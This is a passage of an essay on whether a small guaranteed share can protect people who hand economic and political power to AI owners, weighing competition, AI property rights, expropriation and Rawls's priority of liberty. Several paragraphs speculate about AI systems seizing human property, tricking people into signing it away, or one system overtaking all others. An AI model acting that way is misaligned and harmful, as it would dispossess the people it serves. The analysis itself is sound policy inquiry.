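Amodei's pledge is evidence about Amodei, but the reply depends on a claim about whoever ends up in control. The contest for control may favour people who keep more for themselves.

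### Rivals who give less

Competition could make owners less generous over time even if they all started out generous, and how fast this happened would depend on the share they gave away. Suppose two states reinvest everything they produce and grow by 30 percent a year, and one of them starts giving away 1 percent of its output. Its growth falls to 29.7 percent. After ten years its economy is 2 percent smaller than its rival's, and it takes 300 years to fall to half the size. If it gave away 25 percent, its economy would be 45 percent smaller after ten years.

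This supports the reply, since a 1 percent share is cheap enough to survive a long rivalry that might end a modern welfare state. But the calculation leaves out companies that move to wherever taxes are lowest, for which even a small difference in tax can matter. It also leaves out war, where a small lead at a critical time could be decisive. Leicht notes in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that in cyberattacks, cyberdefence and financial trading there may be no level of AI that is good enough, because what a country needs depends on what its opponent has. Rulers who believe this will find it hard to see any spending on people who don't work as affordable.

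Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) describe a closely related race in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They worry that places with laws against mistreating digital workers could lose out to places without them, until the protections disappear, and they conclude that international coordination becomes more important. Payments to people would face the same competition. A common minimum payment might be easier to negotiate than most treaties because it would cost so little, but it would still need enforcement against the strongest states.

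### Whether owners would keep what they own

Alexander's investor and Hanson's retiree both assume that the law will keep protecting property. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, defends this assumption in *The case for AI property rights*. He asks why the other 49 American states don't take the roughly $1 trillion of property in Alaska. They could amend the Constitution to allow it, and they would win any war. His main answer is that everyone else would fear being next and would stop working and investing.

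In an interview, Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi adds the Russian example. After the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all the country's land and factories, industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. (Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so seizure can't explain the whole collapse.)

Assadi wants the law to let AI systems earn wages and own property, so that they too would have something to lose. He expects them to leave human property alone even when people produce nothing. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that the people in this scenario, unlike the Alaskans, are not useful. The AI systems could take property only from those who don't work, and no one who works would feel threatened. Assadi replies that every AI system will eventually become obsolete, as people did, and will then need its savings, so none of them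 would want to set a precedent for robbing owners who no longer work.

This is a good answer if progress continues and newer systems replace older ones. If the older systems can be upgraded indefinitely, they have less to fear. Assadi asks in response why people couldn't be upgraded too, but Filan thinks machines would be much easier to modify.

Borretti's *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* starts from the same fact, that fear of seizure makes people work less, but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that an obedient AI system would go straight back to work under its new owner. Rich owners would then have no economic function and no army, and in a serious war the state would requisition their companies, as states have often done to rich people without power. In this account, shares in an AI company are no safer than a government payment, and billionaires lose their position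 along with everyone else. Borretti expects officials to lose theirs next, because states that leave decisions to faster machines would beat states that don't.

Assadi and Borretti disagree mainly about what kind of AI will do the work. Assadi's systems have their own goals and savings, so a seizure of property would frighten them, while Borretti's do what they are told. If AI systems are obedient, a seizure would frighten only human investors, who restrain a government only as long as it needs them to decide where to build the next factory or data centre. Current AI companies are trying to build systems that follow instructions, so people counting on shares should probably worry more about Borretti's case than Assadi's. But a state that followed the pattern of past seizures would need a war or another emergency as an excuse, and Borretti doesn't estimate how likely that is.

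Owners can gain power over workers and still lose their position to rival elites, as happened to rich Roman landowners. They turned many free smallholders into dependents, and later emperors bound much of the farm population to the land by law. But the landowners relied on professional soldiers to protect this order, and by the eighth century men whose power came from armies and the church had largely replaced the old senatorial class in western Europe. Senators who adapted early did better than those who relied on their estates.

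Other sceptics doubt that property would mean anything to machines far more capable than people. Such machines might respect one another's claims under rules that exclude us, much as people ignore the boundaries dogs mark. Or they might keep human law and get people to sign away their property in valid contracts. Assadi accepts part of this. He thinks his argument fails if one AI system quickly overtakes everyone else, though he puts the chance of self-improvement rapid enough to cause this at 5 to 10 percent. His own survey of conquests shows how much the gap matters. The British left some Indian royal houses their lands, but in Tasmania, where the difference in technology was extreme and there was no authority to negotiate with, the settlers took everything.

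The gap between the two sides is therefore at least as important to the bargain over power as the law when they sign. A group that gives up control while others gain much more capable AI moves from the Indian case towards the Tasmanian one.

### What protects retirees

Rich countries mostly keep their promises to retired people, although fraud, taxes and inflation sometimes eat into the savings. This is evidence that a group can stop working and keep its property. But retirees have several protections that the nine families would have sold or never had.

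Retirees vote, and they have children and grandchildren who vote. Most workers expect to retire one day, so they have a selfish reason to make sure the system treats retirees fairly. In Hanson's version, humanity as a whole retires, so retirees have no younger relatives who still work. The people who control the AI systems don't expect to retire. Assadi doesn't rely on the example of retirees because there are special norms about old people.

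Hanson's image of retiring to another country is a closer match, because a foreign pensioner usually can't vote there. But the pensioner still has some protection, since they can leave and they bring money from elsewhere that local shops want. In the AI case there may be nowhere else to go, and the money comes from the hosts.

Hanson also mentions in passing that natives of a democracy might worry about large numbers of newcomers voting to overturn the law under which the natives prosper, or revolting if unhappy. He thereby concedes something to the argument about power, since his remark implies that legal protection depends on who can change the law. A commenter on the retirement post also objected that robots planning to turn on their owners could easily tell friend from enemy, whereas today's societies have no such clear division.

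Even a small risk that humans lose their property may add up over time. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a future run by ems, computer emulations of human brains that think far faster than people. Hanson suggests that ems may be reluctant to rob or kill ordinary humans if the two groups share legal, financial and political systems. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in 2016, in an exchange reprinted in Bet On It's *The Age of Em*, that thousands of years of em life would pass in one human year. He calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance over one human year would be about 40 percent. Hanson answered that he was offering a reasonable hope and few guarantees.

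Caplan's figure assumes about 100 generations a year and treats the risk of breaking the rule as independent in each. That may be too pessimistic, because a rule that has survived 99 generations is probably sturdier than a new one. Even so, if "secure" means a yearly risk of 1 percent in a society that changes this fast, each generation's chance of breaking the rule would have to be about one in ten thousand.

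### People outside the countries that host AI

Alexander's 25 percent passes through a government that his American readers elect. Leicht points out that both the voters who could demand a share and the tax base that would pay for it are American. By his count, 193 countries have no frontier AI developer to tax or regulate.

He doesn't expect them to starve. Their economies would probably keep growing, and even a shrinking share of a huge world economy could buy better products than anything on sale in 2026. The reply is therefore fairly sound for them in absolute terms. But they would have little military or industrial power and would be subject to decisions made elsewhere. Leicht describes early examples of such decisions. In April 2026, Anthropic's first list of outside users for its Mythos model included no firm or government outside the US, and the US government intervened when the company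 wanted to widen the list. In a later dispute, he reports, the US government used export controls in a way that effectively cut off global access to another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.

Those decisions concerned access to technology. A payment to foreigners would be easier to end, because no American business would lose customers it needed. The global calculation about billionaires also looks weaker here, because at 10 percent growth people abroad would have to rely on the billionaires' goodwill for more than a century.

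Countries with something AI builders want have better prospects. Leicht thinks middle powers such as Japan and the larger European states still have assets to trade, and he warns them against using these up on second-rate domestic AI. Most poor countries have less to trade.

### How much power a small share needs

A small share has an advantage over a large one, because the people in control gain very little by taking it back. Suppose they consume 990 times as much as today and could raise that to 1,000 times by cancelling the public's 1 percent, but would fall to a tenth of today's consumption if the public or a rival removed them for it. At η = 1, a removal risk of about one in 900 is enough to deter them, and at η = 2, one in a million is enough. Even an owner with linear aims should hold back if the risk is above 1 percent.

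Everyone else's share can be both small and secure only under fairly specific conditions. The economy has to be vast already, or the people in control have to accept giving everyone else a much larger share until it is. The people in control also have to care slightly about everyone else, or believe that someone could remove them. Rival states and firms have to be bound by the same minimum share, so that nobody gains much by dropping it. The law must protect both the share and someone strong enough to defend it.

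The nine families' safety depends on the risk that the tenth family will be removed from power, and the bargain itself can eliminate that risk. They could sell most of their votes and still be safe if the votes they kept gave them one chance in a few hundred of removing the tenth family. If they sold those votes too, they could rely only on the tenth family's goodwill.

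## Rawls's argument that liberty outweighs further wealth

If the tenth family could bind itself forever, so that the water always arrived and nobody ever harmed the other nine families, most of the reasons for keeping the votes would disappear. In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1971) gave a reason for refusing that would still apply. He argued that as people get richer, freedom matters more to them relative to money, and that past some level of wealth it would be irrational to give up any freedom for more money.

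### Choosing rules without knowing who you will be

Rawls asks which rules people would accept for their society if none of them knew whether they would be rich or poor, talented or untalented, religious or not. He calls this imaginary situation the original position. The people in it look after their own interests, but they have to choose rules they could live with whoever they turn out to be.

Rawls argues that people choosing principles for their society, without knowing their own place in it, would give everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and conscience, the right to vote, freedom of association and protection from arbitrary arrest. They would also set rules for sharing income and jobs, but these would rank below the liberties. Rawls calls this ranking the priority of liberty and compares it to the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter counts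 only if the first letters are the same. Under this ranking, a government may limit one basic liberty to protect another, but never to make people richer.

Rawls ranks liberty strictly above further wealth. Taylor (2014), in *The Priority of Liberty*, gives the example of a law against preaching that people should live simply. If enough people followed this preaching, they would produce less, and there would be less to share with the poor. Rawls's rule still forbids the law, however much the poor would gain from it. In his lecture *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls (1981) says the rule holds even when the people who would get richer are the same people who would lose the liberty, as is the case for the nine families.

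Rawls's rule doesn't cover every kind of vote. He leaves an equal right to control natural resources and means of production out of the basic liberties, and lets each society decide about it in light of its own history. The nine families' votes count as a basic liberty, and so are protected, if they are how the valley governs itself, but not if they are only shares in a well.

### The argument of 1971

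In section 82 of the book, Rawls defended the ranking with an argument about growing wealth.

1. As a society gets richer, people meet their most urgent needs, and further wealth serves only less urgent ones.
2. At the same time, it gets easier for people to use their liberties. They care more about pursuing their spiritual and cultural interests, and they want some control over the laws they live under.
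3. Further wealth therefore matters less and less compared with liberty.
4. Beyond some point, accepting less liberty for more wealth "becomes and then remains irrational" for people in the original position.

Rawls's argument starts from the claim that extra consumption is worth less the more a person already has. He made this conditional on institutions not creating most of people's wants. Even if the claim is true, it isn't enough to show that liberty outweighs further wealth. The value of liberty must also fall more slowly than the value of extra consumption as people get richer, or not fall at all. If both fell at the same rate, a rich person would sell their liberty for the same amount of money as a poor person.

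This calculation only illustrates how the two curves interact. Suppose that a person today would accept a small cut in liberty in return for 2 percent more consumption, and that the cut reduces their wellbeing by the same amount however rich they become. The table uses the standard utility formula to show how much more consumption they would ask for in return for the same cut at different levels of wealth.

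| Consumption, as a multiple of today's | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 2% | 7% | 25% |
| 100 | 2% | 23% | no amount is enough |
| 1,000 | 2% | 114% | no amount is enough |
| 10,000 | 2% | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

At η = 1 the price rises in proportion to income, so someone a hundred times as rich asks for a hundred times as much money, which is no harder for them to earn. Above η = 1 the price also rises as a share of income, and eventually no amount is enough. This looks a lot like the point of no return in Rawls's fourth step.

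If liberty also matters less to people as they get richer, the price they ask for giving it up rises less. Suppose η is 1.5 and the cut in liberty matters only a tenth as much to someone who has become a hundred times as rich. They would again ask for 2 percent, not 23. This is plausible because rich people can hire guards and lawyers, move abroad if the laws get worse, or simply lose interest in politics.

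Rawls assumed that liberty becomes more valuable with wealth. This is partly right, since freedom of the press is worth little to someone who can't read, and the right to stand for office is worth little to someone who works every waking hour. But the effect seems strongest when people are escaping poverty. Someone who already has schooling and free time doesn't obviously get more out of free speech by becoming ten times richer.

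### Why Hart thought a temporary sale could be rational

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart published the best-known criticism, *Rawls on Liberty and Its Priority*, in 1973. He imagined people in a moderately prosperous society who get little out of their political rights. They might let an authoritarian government rule for a while if they had good reason to expect much faster growth, and Hart saw nothing irrational in this. Even if Rawls is right that very rich people would never make such a trade, that doesn't explain why people who are still fairly poor should forbid it to themselves, since they could take their rights back once they were affluent.

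Hart's objection is strong partly because Rawls wanted his ranking to apply early. In the 1981 lecture he says that the conditions for it don't require an especially advanced economy, and that the United States had already met them. The argument about growing wealth implies that the ranking applies much later. At η = 1.5, enough extra consumption could make up for the small cut in liberty in the table until people are 10,000 times as rich as today. Even for a cut that people today would accept only in return for 50 percent more consumption, this would be possible until they were about 30 times as rich.

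But Hart's answer also rests on a weak assumption, that people could take their rights back. Acemoglu and Robinson's history of the franchise gives reasons to doubt this, since an authoritarian government that has delivered growth may have no reason to step down. So the best defence of Rawls against Hart is that power is hard to regain, one of the premises Rawls's own argument was supposed to do without.

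Hart also questioned whether self-interest would lead people in the original position to rank liberty above further wealth. Rawls assumes they would guard against the worst outcome, so Hart compared the worst cases. Without the ranking, the unluckiest person is someone who badly wants to use a liberty that others have traded away and doesn't care about the extra wealth. With the ranking, it is someone at the bottom of a society just rich enough for the ranking to apply, who would gladly give up the vote for a better standard of living. Which of them is worse off depends on what they care about, and people in the original position don't know what they will care about.

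Hart considered whether religious freedom might be an easier case, since a believer who can't worship probably loses more than a poor person who can't sell a religious freedom they care little about. That would not justify the same protection for every liberty, and the right to vote is one of the harder cases. Hart suspected that Rawls had, without saying so, given the people in the original position his own ideal of a public-spirited citizen who would never trade political activity for mere comfort.

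### Why a rising price is not an absolute priority

Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, objected to the ranking itself in *John Rawls and the Priority of Liberty*, also from 1973. According to Taylor's *Rawls's Defense of the Priority of Liberty* (2003), Barry called it "outlandishly extreme". Rawls's conclusion is stronger than his premises support. If wealth loses value compared with liberty, it takes more wealth to make up for a given loss of liberty. Absolute priority means that no amount of wealth can make up for any cut in any basic liberty, however small.

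Even when utility has a ceiling, money can make up for a small enough loss of liberty. For the person in the table who is a hundred times as rich as today, with η at 2, no payment makes up for the cut in liberty, but doubling their consumption would make up for a cut a quarter as serious. The smallest cut that no payment can make up for shrinks as people get richer, but it never reaches zero.

Taylor finds the same gap in other arguments by Rawls and calls it the inference fallacy. Showing that an interest is very important doesn't show that people should refuse every trade against it. Even if self-respect is one of the most important things a society can give its members, and equal liberties support it, a small restriction that applies equally to everyone, such as a ban on Holocaust denial for political stability, wouldn't necessarily damage anyone's self-respect.

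Rawls can soften the rule somewhat by distinguishing between restricting a liberty and regulating it. Rules about who may speak when at a public meeting regulate free speech without limiting what anyone may say, so they don't violate the priority of liberty. The rule protects a central range of each liberty, and many of the tiny trades that make absolute priority look absurd fall outside that range. This makes the rule easier to accept, but the argument for it is still missing.

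### What Rawls withdrew, kept and replaced

Rawls came to agree that the argument about growing wealth was a mistake. In the lecture he calls Hart "quite rightly unconvinced" by the grounds he gave in 1971, and in a footnote he writes that he "should not have used the notion of the diminishing marginal significance" of economic advantages. His reason differs from Barry's. Comparing how much a little more wealth matters with how much a little more liberty matters assumes a rate of exchange between them. Rawls wanted a hierarchy in which some interests come before others, with no rate of exchange between them.

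The argument no longer appears in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), although a Pomona College course handout reprints it. Rawls made the revisions in 1975 for a German translation, so he dropped the argument several years before he explained why.

Rawls still ranked liberty above economic gains, and he still applied that ranking only above a certain level of development. The revised section 82 still says that people who can effectively exercise their basic liberties won't exchange some of them for economic gains. Wealth therefore still matters, but as a threshold that a society crosses once. In the 1981 footnote, Rawls says that the gradual changes he could have described in 1971 were the steps by which a society comes to meet the conditions for using its liberties.

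In place of the argument he withdrew, Rawls relies on a view of citizens as free and equal people with two abilities, which he calls moral powers. They can form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life, and they can understand and act on fair terms for living together. The people in the original position choose liberties that protect both abilities.

Freedom of conscience is Rawls's clearest case. Someone who doesn't know whether they will belong to the majority religion can't risk letting the majority suppress the others. Rawls says anyone who did would show that they didn't know what a religious or moral conviction was. People also need to be free to make mistakes, because otherwise they can't find out that their way of life doesn't suit them. Equal liberties also support self-respect, because everyone can be an equal citizen, while some people would always rank low if their standing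 depended on their income.

Rawls makes a more modest case for the vote. He says that the political liberties are "perhaps largely instrumental in preserving the other liberties", and that this is enough to give them the same priority. So his defence of the vote depends on power protecting people's freedom later, rather than their consumption. The commitment problem applies to a promise of free speech just as it does to a promise of water.

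Rawls addresses the sale of political rights directly. He holds that basic liberties are inalienable, which means that the law doesn't recognise any agreement to give them up, however freely made, and that even a large and lasting majority can't vote them away. He borrows from Montesquieu, who thought that citizenship had to be beyond all price to its holder, so selling it was too extravagant an act for anyone to be supposed to do it. Rawls applies this more narrowly, to the people in the original position who choose a society's basic rules. He accepts that actual citizens may care little about some of the liberties, so a survey showing that many people would sell their vote cheaply would not refute him.

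He also requires that the political liberties be worth roughly the same to everyone, so that rich and poor citizens have a fair chance to hold office and influence decisions. He calls this their fair value, and suggests protecting it by keeping political parties independent of large concentrations of private wealth. If the tenth family paid for every election campaign, the other nine would still have their votes, but Rawls would say that their political liberties had lost much of their value.

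### Taylor's repair and its trouble with voting

Rawls admits that he has no decisive answer to someone who thinks every interest can be traded for every other at some rate, and he calls this an impasse. The break-even calculations for the bargain over power make that assumption, so neither approach fully addresses the other.

Taylor tries to go further than Rawls. He argues that only an absolute priority among interests can justify an absolute priority among liberties, and he looks for such a priority among interests in Kant's idea of autonomy. On this view, a person directs their own life by stepping back from their desires and deciding which to pursue. Someone who gave up part of that ability to satisfy their desires more fully would put the less important interest first. Basic liberties take priority because people can't exercise the ability without them.

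Taylor's version also defines more clearly when the ranking starts to apply. A society has to be rich enough that citizens have schools, media and enough free time to form a plan for their lives, but not so rich that it can help them carry the plan out, for example by paying for professional training or new businesses. Below this threshold, a government may restrict liberties if that is the best way to reach it. This gives Hart part of what he wanted, because it allows a temporary sacrifice of liberty in a poor country but not in a comfortable one.

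Taylor acknowledges limits to his own repair. Some liberties support autonomy only indirectly. If a state saved money by weakening protections against arbitrary arrest and spent it on media that help people make informed choices, their autonomy might be no worse overall. So a theory designed to exclude trades of liberty for wealth would still allow a few. Taylor also concludes that the defence works only for people who accept the Kantian ideal. Rawls therefore can't use it in his later work, where he looks for principles that citizens with very different philosophies can share.

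The argument from autonomy doesn't directly cover the vote, because people don't need to vote to decide how to live. Rawls holds that the vote protects the other liberties. To test this view, Taylor imagines a country where a random tenth of the population votes at each election and the rest stay at home. Politicians would face the same mix of interests as before, so other liberties would probably be about as safe, and 90 percent of people would save their time. If the vote mattered only as protection, it is hard to see what would be wrong with this.

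This example doesn't help the tenth family, though, because one family that permanently holds all the votes isn't a random sample of the valley and has interests of its own.

Taylor suggests that voting lets people use their sense of justice by helping to make fair laws for others. He admits that this would rank political liberties above civil ones such as freedom of conscience, while Rawls gave them equal weight. His suggestion also comes close to the ideal of the public-spirited citizen that Hart suspected lay behind Rawls's argument. A person who finds politics tedious may reasonably ask why their autonomy requires taking part in it.

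### What remains of the argument

Most of these objections don't refute the weaker claim that the price of liberty rises with wealth. That claim requires η to be above zero and the value of liberty not to fall as fast as the value of consumption. The price rises steeply only if η is well above 1 or if liberty becomes more valuable with wealth.

The timing of a sale matters because people ask a higher price for their liberty as they get richer. In the table, with η at 1.5, a person at today's consumption would accept the small cut in liberty for 2 percent more consumption. If growth makes them a hundred times as rich whether or not they sell, they will later want 23 percent more for the same cut. A buyer therefore does best to make the offer early, while people are still poor enough to accept less. Someone who expects to become rich anyway should compare the offer with the price they would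 ask then.

If the transfer is what makes them rich, the sale can still be a good one. Raising consumption to a hundred times today's level adds about 90 times as much wellbeing as this small cut takes away. But once they are rich, they should want the liberty back, and would pay up to 17 percent of their consumption for it at η = 1.5, or 67 percent at η = 2. They could use part of the proceeds to undo the sale, as Hart's citizens do when they recover their rights.

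They need a willing seller for this. If the price of power rises with wealth, it is highest for the tenth family, which is the richest in the valley.
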